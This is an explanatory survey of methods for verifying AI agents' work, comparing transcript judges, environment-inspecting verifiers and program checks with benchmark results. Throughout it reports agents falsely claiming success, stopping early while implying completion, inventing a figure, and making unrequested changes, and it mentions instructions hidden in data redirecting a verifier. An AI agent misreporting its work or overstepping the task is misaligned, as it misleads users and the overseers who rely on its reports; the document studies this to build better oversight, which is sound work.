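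These inserted faults are probably easier to find than natural ones. Each is a single departure from a fixed six-step script, and in the runs with a wrong refund, the reply still gives the authorised amount, so the record contradicts itself. Mohammadi also used the 14B model as the agent in 60 episodes and labelled them with a rule checker that cannot detect two of the six faults. In a rerun, the full-record judge flagged 4 of the 47 episodes that the checker passed and 6 of the 13 that it marked as faulty. In the other seven, the agent had looked up the order and then stopped, with a reply that reads as though the matter were settled. The judge caught 44 of the 50 inserted early stops in the same rerun.

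### Confident endings

Such endings are common. Advani's τ²-bench episodes came from eight model families and included 616 false successes, 6% of all episodes and 36% of the failed ones. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. The share was only 3% on the telecom tasks. Advani suggests this may be because the customer can check the phone themselves, but the benchmark has only one domain of this kind. A person who read 200 of the failed episodes agreed with the phrase-based labels on 91.5% of them.

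Advani repeated the count on AppWorld, where agents write code to use simulated email, payment and shopping apps. When they stop, the agents record "success" or "fail" in a database. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed episodes with such a record, the agent had claimed success. The figure covers only two of the four agent designs, because the other two never recorded "fail".

Advani tested how well five judges could separate false successes from real ones on τ²-bench. The best AUROC was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. In another test, Sonnet received the benchmark's task specification, including the list of expected actions, and scored 0.632, so missing information cannot explain most of the failure. None of the five was a 2026 model, and current models may do better.

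Part of the explanation is that the judges believed what the agents told them. In failed episodes, three of the judges gave suspicion scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower when the agent ended confidently than when it admitted failure or handed over. Removing the closing message raised Sonnet's AUROC only from 0.576 to 0.640, so confident wording doesn't explain the whole problem.

Advani then trained three text classifiers on labelled episodes. The first feeds counts of words and two-word phrases into a logistic regression, the second feeds the same kind of counts into a set of decision trees, and the third is DeBERTa, a small language model. On tasks absent from the training data, they reached AUROCs of 0.85, 0.83 and 0.83. The decision trees took about a millisecond per episode, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

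Some of this advantage may come from recognising the type of task. Telecom accounts for 44% of the successful episodes but only 15 of the 616 false successes. A rule that only recognised telecom conversations would have an AUROC of about 0.71 on the whole collection, whereas Advani balanced the judges' test set across domains. The classifiers scored between 0.66 and 0.70 when trained on airline episodes and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. Adding 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain brought the logistic regression back to 0.83, so a company would need episodes whose outcomes it already knew.

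In Advani's comparison, reviewing the most suspicious 10% of episodes finds 72% of false successes when decision trees choose the episodes, but only 13% when the best judge does. The ratio of 72 to 13 does not measure the difference for equal effort, because the two methods were tested on sets with very different shares of false successes. The published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of episodes in the decision trees' test and nearly half in the judge's, where even a perfect judge could have found little more than 20% of them by flagging one episode in ten. The decision trees still did much better, since they caught a larger share of false successes while flagging about 5% of correct episodes, compared with about 8% for the judge.

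The AppWorld result doesn't measure how well a verifier separates invalid work from correct work, because every episode in that test had failed. The task was to separate agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure. The decision trees had an AUROC of 0.95 on this task, and the best judge had 0.54. A perfect verifier would reject every episode with equal confidence and score 0.5. A company could also learn which agents had claimed success by reading the status field.

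### Defects that span several turns

Messages in a longer conversation can each look reasonable but contradict one another. The agent in *Catching One in Five* searches a menu, fills a cart and places the order after the customer confirms it. Zhang and colleagues ran this production system on conversations with simulated customers, each with five to nine customer turns, in English and Mandarin.

In one conversation, the customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. To judge the agent's response, a verifier has to compare the allergy with the items added earlier. In another conversation, the customer asks for the price of a flat white, asks two questions about caffeine, and then says "just confirm my order". The order is three turns back, and the agent may have lost it or changed its price. The built-in judge reported no failure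 in either case.

Zhang and colleagues rate how well the judge catches each kind of defect, but these are qualitative ratings, not measured rates:

| Defect | What a judge must compare | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Invented statistic, or reply in the wrong language | nothing outside the turn | medium |
| Wrong price or total | the reply and the tool result | low |
| Item in the cart that the customer did not order | several turns | low |
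| Order placed without confirmation, or confirmation ignored | several turns | very low |
| Agent still escalating after the customer says "never mind" | the whole conversation | almost none |
| "My order" matched to the wrong proposal | the whole conversation | almost none |

The judge's notes suggest that it can follow a conversation, despite its poor ratings in the table. In 220 conversations, it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs. Of these, 114 described a problem with the confirmation step or the cart, the kinds of defect that the table rates as rarely caught. The rubric had no category for them, and 113 of the 114 conversations received their low score under "brand voice". The release gate ignored the scores. It failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, so none of the 125 notes led it to fail a conversation. The system's failure to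 catch any of 23 defects in one batch therefore mainly reflects how the gate was programmed.

Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories and letting them block a release. That would probably block many good conversations too. The judge wrote a suspected-bug note for 57% of conversations, whereas two people who independently read a sample of 80 found defects in 15 (19%) and 9 (11%). The samples may differ, and careful readers miss some defects, but reviewers probably wouldn't confirm most of the notes. Nobody has yet compared the notes with human labels one by one.

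### Rubrics and screenshots

Rosset and colleagues built the most elaborate transcript judge of this group, the Universal Verifier, for agents that operate a web browser. They base it on four principles:

- The rubric should have specific criteria that do not overlap, so that one early mistake does not cost points several times.
- The judge should score how well the agent worked separately from whether the user got what they wanted.
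- It should distinguish mistakes from obstacles that the agent could not control, such as a login wall or a product that is out of stock.
- It should consider every screenshot, without putting them all into one prompt.

The verifier first writes the rubric from the task alone, in a separate model call. Earlier versions wrote and scored it in the same call, and the model tended to invent criteria that the agent had already met. The verifier then rates each screenshot for relevance to each criterion and keeps the best few per criterion. It scores the rubric once from the agent's actions and text and again with the screenshots, because a mismatch can reveal an invented claim. In one run, the agent reported an improvement of 6.2% from a research abstract that gave 2.8%, and the verifier caught the difference. A separate pass looks for unrequested side effects, such as an item added to a cart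 when the user only wanted to compare delivery times. A typical run with 47 screenshots takes 65 model calls.

The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned:

$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} \text{points earned}_i}{\sum_{i \in A} \text{maximum points}_i},$$

where $A$ contains only the criteria that apply. If the task is to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if there are none, the criterion for ordinary blueberries drops out when organic ones are available. The outcome score is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product, meets a login wall and reports it can earn full marks for process and still fail on outcome. For deciding whether to release a result as finished, the outcome score is the relevant one.

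*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sent the judge the entire record, including every screenshot, in one request. These requests could reach 500 megabytes, a size that only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted. The judge also received a list of subgoals for each task and decided which subgoal each step served and whether the step completed that subgoal. The best model correctly identified whether the agent had completed a subgoal in 94.1% of cases, close to the 95.6% for a second human annotator.

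The model was much worse at recognising that a subgoal was impossible, giving this answer in 5% of its judgements, compared with 15% for people. Wang and colleagues do not separate errors on completed subgoals from errors on uncompleted ones, so these figures do not give a catch rate. The figures do suggest that a recent model can use a very long record when its instructions specify what to look for.

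### What a stricter judge does to correct runs

Rosset and colleagues compared their verifier with the WebVoyager and WebJudge judges on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model that operates a browser. In-house annotators labelled 140 runs, and annotators from the company Browserbase labelled another 106. In the published error rates, success is the positive class. The table shows these rates converted using the outcome labels.

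| Judge | Model | In-house: catch rate | In-house: wrongly withheld | Browserbase: catch rate | Browserbase: wrongly withheld |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 55% | 24% | 40% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 90% | 44% | 72% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 78% | 33% | 60% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 93% | 57% | 74% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 99% | 32% | 92% | 31% |

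The Universal Verifier accepted almost no failed runs, but it rejected nearly a third of the correct ones. Giving WebJudge a stronger model made it stricter but no better at telling failed runs from correct ones. On the in-house runs, it rejected 15 percentage points more of the failed runs and 24 points more of the correct ones, so the gap between the two rejection rates shrank from 45 points to 36. With the same model, the Universal Verifier's gap was 67 points, which supports the claim that its design matters, not only its model. However, Rosset and colleagues developed the verifier over dozens of experiments scored on the in-house labels, so those results probably overstate its performance.

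The Browserbase labels favour the verifier in a different way. The annotators first judged each run on their own, then saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning and could revise their labels. The table uses the revised labels. In the same analysis, the verifier withheld 35% of correct runs when measured against the revised labels and 62% when measured against the initial ones.

The published rates imply that the annotators originally considered about 30 of the 106 runs successful and later only about 17. The verifier accepted about 11 of the successful runs in both cases. Its rate of wrongful withholding fell because about a dozen of the runs it had rejected no longer counted as correct.

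Some of those changes were surely right. In one annotator's example, the agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It had set every filter correctly, and the annotator noticed a cheaper car on the results page only after reading the verifier's reasoning. But of the 34 judgements that annotators changed, 33 moved towards the verifier's verdict, and people who have just read a confident argument may agree with it too easily. Showing the disputed runs to new annotators without the verdict could separate real corrections from undue agreement.

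Whether the verifier "agrees with humans as often as humans agree with each other" also depends on the choice of labels. Rosset and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The verifier's kappa was 0.58 against the labels that its own reasoning had influenced, but 0.39 against the independent ones, which is lower than the 0.57 between two annotators working independently.

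The development notes show how a strict verifier can reject good work. An early rubric for a task of finding a concert and songs by its performers deducted points for missing ticket prices and Spotify links, which the user had not requested, so a run that had completed the task failed. Another version failed an agent for stating without proof that most courses on Coursera, an online learning site, are free to audit. Rosset and colleagues responded with rules that separate trivial faults from critical ones.

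The tradeoff also depends on which model does the scoring. With the same rubrics on the in-house runs, GPT-5.2 caught every failed run and withheld 28% of the correct ones, while GPT-5.1 caught 88% of the failed runs and withheld 14% of the correct ones.

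## Verifiers that inspect the environment

A verifier with read access to the shop's database can look up the new order, find both lamps and compare their brightness, even if the agent never did. It can check anything the database stores, including facts missing from the transcript. Unlike a transcript judge, it also has to decide what to look for in the database, find it among thousands of records, read those records at the right moment, and leave them unchanged.

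### From task to verdict

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, describe a verifier for agents that operate phones and computers. It starts when the agent stops, and on a live machine it works in four stages:

1. It lists the installed apps, the relevant folders and the structure of the databases it can reach.
2. From the user's instruction and this overview, a model drafts two lists of requirements and merges them. Each requirement is one fact about the final state, either mandatory or optional.
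3. For each mandatory requirement, the model writes two checks that look in different places where possible. A check consists of permitted reads, such as a file read or a database query, and a condition that the results must meet. A program evaluates simple conditions, and another model call decides the rest.
4. A program combines the findings. One read of stored data is enough to confirm a requirement, but it takes two separate reads to refute one. The program accepts the episode if every mandatory requirement holds, rejects it if any fails, and otherwise abstains.

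The overview comes first because a model that has no information about the phone tends to guess. It might reject correct work by requiring a photo to be in a particular folder when the app saves photos elsewhere. The instructions for the second stage therefore forbid requiring any storage location that the user did not name.

The program also labels each piece of evidence by its source. It treats the agent's closing message and stated intentions only as assertions, which can suggest where to look but cannot confirm that a requirement was met.

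*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru et al., 2026) describes a verifier called Sauron that ties verdicts more closely to evidence. Sauron receives a rubric written under human direction, so it does not have to work out the requirements. In one example, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a house-fund report, and the agent replies that it has done so. Sauron's investigator, a model with search and reading tools, finds an Amazon total of $1,147 in the saved report but $1,832.48 in the account data the agent had retrieved.

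To report a mismatch, the investigator must submit a claim with the location of each source. A separate component fetches the cited material again. It compares exact values in code and sends anything that needs interpretation to a model call that sees only the claim and the cited text. For example, a claim that the agent emailed the report fails this check if the cited message does not exist. The final verdict must rest on claims that passed, and Sauron saves them with the verdict as a receipt that a person can audit.

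Proving that something did not happen needs more care, because a search may find nothing only because it used the wrong word. To establish that the agent never called a certain tool, Sauron's program scans every recorded call.

Both verifiers reject uncertain cases. Sauron marks a criterion as unmet if its budget runs out, and Sun and colleagues count abstentions as rejections. The eight-message check on the retail tasks instead accepted uncertain cases.

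### Two runs on an Android phone

In one task that Sun and colleagues describe, the agent had to record a single video. It recorded three clips and reported success. A judge given the final screenshot accepted the run, as did a model-written script for testing this task. VeriCUA read the media store, Android's index of photos and videos, and rejected the run because of the extra clips. It can tell new files from old ones because it saves a record of the phone's storage before the agent starts.

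VeriCUA's instructions for writing requirements include almost the same example, stating that "take one video" means exactly one new video. Its developers probably knew about this kind of error before the test, so the results on these phone tasks may somewhat overstate VeriCUA's performance.

In another run, the agent had to fill a media player's queue in a given order. The screenshot judge and the generated script both marked the run as a failure. VeriCUA accepted the run after finding the right items in the right order in the app's playback database. A final screenshot may not show the whole queue, and a script written without exploring the app can query the wrong place. A verifier can therefore withhold correct work even when it has access to the data.

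### VeriCUA on live machines and on recordings

Sun and colleagues tested the verifier on AndroidWorld (phone tasks), OSWorld (desktop tasks) and ScienceBoard (scientific software). All three methods used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. The table gives the published figures as catch rates and wrongful withholding rates. The published false-positive rates for AndroidWorld do not quite match the other figures, so its catch rates come from counts that are consistent with those figures.

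| Tasks | Verifier | Accuracy | Catch rate | Wrongly withheld |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AndroidWorld | Screenshot judge | 78% | 85% | 30% |
| | Generated script | 82% | 80% | 15% |
| | VeriCUA | 91% | 93% | 12% |
| OSWorld | Screenshot judge | 73% | 72% | 25% |
| | Generated script | 76% | 74% | 22% |
| | VeriCUA | 80% | 86% | 29% |
| ScienceBoard | Screenshot judge | 72% | 75% | 40% |
| | Generated script | 77% | 78% | 28% |
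| | VeriCUA | 86% | 95% | 40% |

VeriCUA caught the largest share of invalid work on every benchmark, but on OSWorld and ScienceBoard it withheld more correct work than the generated script did. It reached no decision on 18% to 30% of episodes, and these abstentions account for many of its rejections. Accuracy is a poor measure on ScienceBoard because only 40 of the 169 runs were correct. A verifier that rejected every run there would be 76% accurate, which is better than the screenshot judge.

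On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA decided 45% of episodes and withheld 42% of the correct ones when it could inspect only the screen. When it could also inspect files and databases, it decided 82% of episodes and withheld 12% of the correct ones, accepting ten correct episodes that it could not confirm from the screen alone. It accepted 3 of the 41 invalid episodes in both versions, so the additional access did not help it catch more failures in this test.

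A live check took 97 seconds and used 39,200 tokens per episode, compared with 60 seconds and 16,200 tokens for the generated script. VeriCUA spent about half of its time writing the checks and a third evaluating their conditions. The reads and the initial overview together took less than ten seconds.

When VeriCUA judges a recording, it can inspect only what someone saved, such as screenshots, action logs and sometimes a text description of each screen. Its accuracy on these recordings ranged from 70% for the hard part of OSReward, a human-labeled collection, to 94% for AndroidWorld. Across five test sets, it was 1.4 to 4.7 points more accurate than the best of three transcript judges.

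These checks used 150,000 to 208,000 tokens per episode on WebArena and 345,000 to 378,000 on OSReward. Sun and colleagues give no times for recordings. The test sets differ, but the higher token use makes sense because one database query can settle a question that otherwise requires searching many images.

VeriCUA's advantage on recordings also depends on which judge it is compared with. OSReward's own judge, which makes a single model call, scored 87.0% on the full collection, and VeriCUA scored 87.2% with the same model. On the hard part, OSReward's judge scored 57.0% and VeriCUA 70.4%. An extended search of a recording seems worthwhile mainly for difficult cases.

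### The same model with and without access

The VeriCUA comparisons change several things at once. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of access to the environment more directly by having the same model judge the same episodes with and without inspection tools. The benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 recorded episodes. Some involve web searches, where the judge can open the cited pages. The others involve files, databases and office documents, for which Shi and colleagues rebuilt the state each agent left.

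They report F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

With success as the positive class, access raised F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The published error rates for the tasks with a rebuilt state show where the improvement came from. Each cell gives the rate without access, then with it.

| Tasks | DeepSeek: catch rate | DeepSeek: wrongly withheld | GPT-5 mini: catch rate | GPT-5 mini: wrongly withheld |
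|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Files | 50% → 51% | 30% → 9% | 58% → 62% | 34% → 25% |
| Postgres database | 30% → 43% | 11% → 6% | 54% → 65% | 26% → 29% |
| PowerPoint | 89% → 89% | 54% → 21% | 86% → 84% | 67% → 29% |
| Word | 61% → 72% | 25% → 17% | 61% → 72% | 56% → 28% |
| Excel | 67% → 81% | 28% → 21% | 63% → 91% | 35% → 25% |

Averaged over the five kinds of task, the catch rate rose by 8 points for DeepSeek and 11 for GPT-5 mini, while wrongful withholding fell by 15 and 17 points respectively. Access helped the verifiers recognise correct work more than it helped them catch failures, as with VeriCUA on AndroidWorld. The Word and Excel sets contain only 24 and 38 episodes, so the figures for each are uncertain.

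The database row is the most similar to the retail tasks, and its result is discouraging. DeepSeek accepted 57% of the failed episodes even though it could query every table.

Shi and colleagues found that the judges' mistakes rarely came from failing to inspect the environment. On file tasks, 56% of DeepSeek's errors came from misreading what a tool returned and 37% from faulty reasoning about correct evidence. In one episode, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The judge compared every file, found the remaining copies and considered the correct interpretation of the task, but then accepted the agent's interpretation as "defensible".

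A better model can also partly make up for a lack of access to the environment. Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 of 75.1 when judging from the transcript alone, higher than GPT-5 mini with tools. These are older models, and a current one may make fewer mistakes with the same evidence.

### Sauron and its rivals

Sanayei and colleagues compared five verifiers that differ in what they may read. The test used 100 episodes in which an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 acted as a personal assistant. All five verifiers receive the user's request, the rubric and the agent's final reply:

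- Autorubric reads nothing else.
- Gandalf can also inspect the final state and the files, but not the transcript.
- Archipelago compares snapshots from before and after the episode and reads the files that changed, also without the transcript.
- Agent-as-a-Judge reads the files and the transcript in a fixed sequence of steps.
- Sauron searches the final state, the files and the transcript, and chooses each query in light of what it has already found.

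Each verdict covers one criterion, not a whole episode. Annotators marked about 770 of the 2,586 criteria as unmet. "Unmet" is the positive class, so recall is the share of unmet criteria that the verifier catches. The results below are for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost for 100 episodes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sauron | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.96 | $298 |
| Gandalf | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 | $388 |
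| Archipelago | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | $2,058 |
| Autorubric | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.65 | $76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.52 | $235 |

The bottom two results are not far above the F1 of 0.46 that a verifier would get by marking every criterion as unmet. Agent-as-a-Judge did badly even though it could read both the files and the transcript, which suggests that how a verifier searches matters as much as its permissions.

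Autorubric's F1 was between 0.64 and 0.70 with all eight models in the study. If the reply says only that the report is up to date, a judge cannot confirm that the stored savings goal is $20,000. It can accept the agent's claim, guess that the criterion failed, or abstain, and Sanayei and colleagues score any abstention as an error. With GPT-5.6 Sol, about 31% of the criteria that the agent had met were scored as Autorubric errors for this reason.

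Switching Autorubric from the small GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol raised its F1 only from 0.64 to 0.65, while its cost rose from $1.70 to $76. Sauron reached 0.91 on Luna for $7.80, so access to the evidence made far more difference than the model's capability.

The gap between Sauron and Gandalf is harder to interpret. Sauron agreed with the final labels on 97% of criteria and Gandalf on 95%. Two independent annotators had agreed on 95%, so the difference between the verifiers is small compared with the annotators' disagreement. Sanayei and colleagues also chose Sauron's search budgets using 50 other episodes from the same private collection, while the rivals ran with their default settings.

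They then reviewed all 65 of Sauron's disagreements with the labels. In 48 of them, Sauron applied a criterion more strictly than the annotators did. For example, it marked one criterion as unmet because the report gave a billing date as May 22 without the year. Only three disagreements concerned the evidence itself.

Precision and recall figures can obscure whether an error passes bad work or flags acceptable work. Some criteria describe misbehaviour, such as changing a subscription without permission, so "unmet" is the good outcome. For 14 of the 21 unmet criteria that Sauron marked as met, it reported misbehaviour that the annotators judged had not occurred. These errors lower recall, but they are false alarms about acceptable work.

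The 48 strict readings amount to about one for every two episodes. If a company withheld every episode that failed at least one criterion, such readings could block many good results, even with 97% accuracy on individual criteria.

### Faults that only the state reveals

Sanayei and colleagues also built 637 matched pairs, with a fault in only one version of each pair. They scored verifiers by paired discrimination, as Mohammadi did for refund requests. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions. Gandalf detected 52% of the faults and raised false alarms on 43% of the clean versions. Adding the full transcript to Gandalf's input raised its detection rate to 74% and lowered its false alarm rate to 7%.

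In one type of fault, a tool reports saving a value that is missing from the stored state. The transcript looks normal, so a verifier has to compare the transcript with the database to detect the fault. Sauron separated all of these pairs correctly. Archipelago, which reads the changes in state, also had a perfect score of +1.00. Autorubric scored −0.20 even with the full transcript.

On a similar fault, where the stored value differs from the reported one, Autorubric scored −0.94. The low score probably comes from abstentions rather than from objecting to clean versions far more often than to faulty ones, since Autorubric cannot see the difference between them. The scoring rule counts an abstention as a missed fault in the faulty version and a false alarm in the clean one, so a judge that always answered "I can't tell" would score −1, even though that is the right answer without access to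 the state.

### Why bounded queries cost less

Sauron's tools return only part of a source at a time. They return at most 20 matches per search, 6,000 characters per event, and 24,000 characters per response. The investigator first searches broadly, then opens the passages it needs.

The saving comes from the way model calls work. A model does not remember earlier calls, so the program sends the whole conversation again at every turn. Suppose the instructions take $B$ tokens, the transcript takes $L$, and each turn adds about $q$ tokens of results. Over $T$ turns, the model then reads

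$$TB + TL + q\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

tokens. For a transcript of 40,000 tokens and an investigation of 20 turns, the middle term alone is 800,000 tokens. Bounded queries remove this term and replace it with the much smaller passages that the investigator opens.

In a test on 860 verdicts, putting the full transcript into Sauron's prompt raised F1 by only 0.01 and tripled the cost. The cost rose mainly because the investigation took 2.65 times as many turns. The cost per turn rose by only about 14%, because providers charge less for text that they have recently processed. Removing Sauron's access to the transcript lowered F1 by 0.15 and left the cost unchanged.

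Sauron saves more by grouping criteria that need the same evidence. Investigating each criterion separately raised the cost by 63% and lowered F1 by 0.01. Sauron also checks claims against their sources. Leaving out this step made it 40% cheaper but lowered F1 by 0.03.

On the 100 assistant episodes, Sauron read 67 million tokens, Archipelago 82 million and Gandalf 147 million. Archipelago cost seven times as much as Sauron but read only about a fifth more, so the amount of reading does not explain the difference in cost. Archipelago may cost more partly because it judges each criterion separately and can reuse less text. In the fault tests, providers had already cached 80% of Sauron's input but only 16% of Archipelago's.

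The advantage disappears when a verifier has to read nearly everything. On TRAIL, a collection of agent transcripts with labelled errors, Sauron had to rule out 21 kinds of error in each transcript. It found more errors than Gandalf but cost $841, compared with $441 for Gandalf.

### Keeping the inspection read-only

Telling a model not to change anything is weak protection, because the model may misunderstand a command or follow an instruction hidden in the data. Restricted credentials are more reliable. For example, a shop can give the verifier a read-only database account, so that the database rejects any attempt to add, change or delete rows.

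This is not always possible. VeriCUA has full administrator rights on the phone, because many apps keep their data where ordinary accounts cannot read it. Its program therefore accepts only commands from a fixed list of reads and rejects arguments that could run other commands. Before and after the checks run, it also computes a fingerprint of the stored data they read. A changed fingerprint reveals an accidental write but does not prevent it, and the fingerprint covers only the data that the program includes.

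A snapshot offers stronger protection. Sun and colleagues saved the complete state of the simulated phone after each episode and could restore it in about 15 seconds. Every verifier then started from the same state, and the next restore erased any changes. The generated script had unrestricted access to the phone, so they ran it last.

When Sauron needs to run its own code, for example to find error values in a spreadsheet, it runs the code on disposable copies of the agent's files. After excluding office tasks that did not end in the same state each time, Shi and colleagues repeat the agent's recorded actions on a separate machine. A company could not do this with a live payment system, because repeating the actions would charge the customer again.

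Copies matter because even inspections that seem harmless can change the environment. A test suite may create temporary files or insert rows into a database. Opening an email app can mark a message as read, and opening a document can trigger an automatic save. VeriCUA leaves the clipboard until after all its other reads because reading it disturbs the screen.

Such traces can also distort the verdict. If a task requires an output file and the verifier's test run creates it, a later check for the file will pass even if the agent never created it. Checks with side effects should therefore run last or in their own copy of the environment.

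### When to read the state

A snapshot captures a single moment, so it misses a change that has not arrived yet. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) studied this problem on a live data service that spans several storage sites. Agents had to copy a file to a named site within 30 seconds. A program outside the agent's session checked the number of bytes at the target every three seconds.

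In 56 runs without an artificial fault, the file arrived before the deadline in 33 and after it in 4. In the other 19, it never arrived because the agent had not requested the transfer or had named the wrong target. The study repeated the count for earlier and later cut-offs, which shows what a single read at each moment would have found:

| Seconds after the start | Files that had arrived | On-time copies that a single read would reject |
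|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0 | 33 of 33 |
| 20 | 15 | 18 of 33 |
| 25 | 24 | 9 of 33 |
| 30 | 33 | 0 of 33 |

A verifier that read the state after 10 seconds would have withheld every correct result. In practice, the agents often checked their own work before reporting, which gave the file time to arrive. A verifier that read the state once, when the agent reported, rejected no correct copies and accepted one of the 23 failures. A judge that read only the transcript accepted none of the failures but did not accept 20 of the 33 correct runs.

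What a verifier reads also matters. Agents falsely reported success in 21 runs, and in 20 of those they had looked at the service first. In five of the 20, the agent relied on the transfer job's status while the target still held no data, and in four it read the total size of a folder instead of the size of the file. A verifier that reads the same fields would make the same mistakes.

In a second task, agents had to delete a file from every site. A single read at the time of the report accepted 9 of 16 failed deletions. Orzechowski and colleagues count a task as fulfilled if any read up to the deadline finds the required state. If the read at the time of the report checked for the same state, most of the nine deletions were probably complete but late, because the task would have counted as fulfilled if an earlier read had found that state. Whether accepting them is an error depends on how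 much the deadline matters to the user.

The same definition can also pass work that is later undone. If a copy arrives after 12 seconds and another process removes it after 20, the episode still passes because the read at 12 seconds settled the verdict. Requiring the state to hold at the deadline as well would catch this case, but not a change that someone reverses an hour later. The study found no such reversals. Later reads confirmed all 109 copies and all 50 deletions that its checks had approved in a separate set of runs.

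Repeated reading takes little compute when a program does it. Checking every three seconds took about 0.2 seconds of processor time per task per minute. A model-driven verifier could work out once which record to read, then have a program repeat the query until the deadline.

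## Checks written as code for each task

A program check is a script that a person or a model writes from the task description before the agent starts. The script consists of assertions, which are conditions that must hold in the final state. The same script runs on every attempt, usually without a model call. It gives quick, repeatable verdicts, and anyone can read which condition failed. However, the author has to foresee every acceptable result, whereas a model that inspects the environment after the episode can adapt to what it finds.

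### A script for the lamp exchange

This invented script checks Mei Kovacs's exchange. It receives one copy of the shop's database from before the conversation and one from after it.

```python
def check(before, after):
    order = after["orders"][ORDER_ID]
    assert order["status"] == "exchange requested"
    assert order["items_returned"] == [OLD_LAMP]
    assert len(order["items_wanted"]) == 1

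    lamp = after["items"][order["items_wanted"][0]]
    assert lamp["product"] == "desk lamp"
    assert lamp["brightness"] == "low"
    assert lamp["power"] == "AC adapter"
```

The script rejects the episode if any assertion fails. The agent ordered a medium-brightness lamp, so the brightness assertion fails. If the agent had also returned the water bottle, the assertion about returned items would have failed.

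Suppose the author also gives the script the list of tool calls and adds this assertion:

```python
    assert [call["name"] for call in calls] == [
        "find_user_by_name_and_postcode",
        "get_order",
        "get_product",
        "exchange_items",
    ]
```

This is too strict. An agent that finds the customer by email, or reads the order twice, can file the right exchange and still fail. A fair assertion would enforce only the shop's authentication rule, by requiring some identity check before the exchange.

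The original script is also too loose, because it looks at only one order. If the agent cancelled another of Mei's orders by mistake, every assertion would still hold. A few more lines catch this:

```python
    for other in before["users"][USER_ID]["orders"]:
        if other != ORDER_ID:
            assert after["orders"][other] == before["orders"][other]
```

The script can also require that nothing else in the database has changed. This works on a benchmark, but in a live shop it would reject correct work because other customers place orders during the conversation.

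An earlier approach compares the agent's actions with a reference solution, which avoids writing separate assertions. The verifier in ARE, an agent platform that Meta released in 2025, matches the agent's write actions against a prepared list. It ignores reads, compares values such as identifiers exactly, and uses a model to compare free text such as emails. On hand-labelled runs, it agreed with people more often than a model judge did. Ignoring reads avoids the mistake in the strict assertion above, but someone still has to supply the correct actions for every task.

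### Comparisons with human labels

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents program checks for 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. For each application, a coding agent wrote commands that read the application's stored state, such as spreadsheet cells or browser bookmarks, and then tested the commands on the running application. Each task's check combines an average of about seven conditions.

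People labelled 120 completed runs as successes or failures. The program checks matched 113 of these labels, and a model judge matched 95. The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, picked the steps most likely to contain evidence, and looked at the screenshots from those steps. It could also request more screenshots.

The judge did worse because many mistakes in desktop software are barely visible. An agent may type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, or edit a field in a panel that is partly hidden. In a terminal, the decisive line may have scrolled off the screen. A program that reads the cell or the saved file avoids these problems, but a model judge that could run the same commands to read them might have closed much of the gap.

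The program checks had also been repaired. Wei and colleagues ran a strong agent on 450 simple tasks and had a model evaluate each run independently. The model and the program check disagreed on 159 runs, and the check was at fault in 76 of these. An automatic procedure repaired 68 of the 76. On the 120 labelled runs, the checks' agreement with people rose from 85% to 94%. Without the repairs, the program checks would have led the model judge by about 6 percentage points instead of 15.

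Some requirements are unsuited to checking by a program. For example, a diagram's file may list the boxes and arrows without making clear whether an arrow visibly connects the right two boxes. Wei and colleagues left 17 tasks with such requirements out of the benchmark, so the result applies only to tasks whose outcomes a program can read.

*Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse order, with the model judge slightly ahead of the program checks. The benchmark has 65 simulated websites, and both graders can read the server's log of requests. The program checks compare the log with fixed conditions. The judge, which runs on Gemini 3.5 Flash, also receives screenshots and a rubric. Because it can read the log, it does not have to infer everything from the screen.

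A person labelled 120 of 3,759 episodes from ten small open-weight agents without seeing either verdict. The sample deliberately included many episodes on which the graders disagreed:

| Which grader accepted | Episodes | Audited | Correct according to the person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both | 1,235 | 30 | 30 |
| Model judge only | 187 | 36 | 34 |
| Program checks only | 81 | 24 | 19 |
| Neither | 2,256 | 30 | 3 |

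When the judge and the program checks disagreed about an episode, the work was usually correct and the grader that rejected it had been too strict. The judge was right in 34 of the 36 cases where only it accepted the episode, and the program checks were right in 19 of the 24 cases where only they did.

One row of the published audit is inconsistent. For the 24 episodes that only the program checks accepted, it lists the checks as right in 19 and the judge as right in 7. These numbers add up to 26, but they should add up to 24 because only one of two opposing verdicts can be right. The accompanying text also gives 19. The conclusion would be the same if the correct number were 17.

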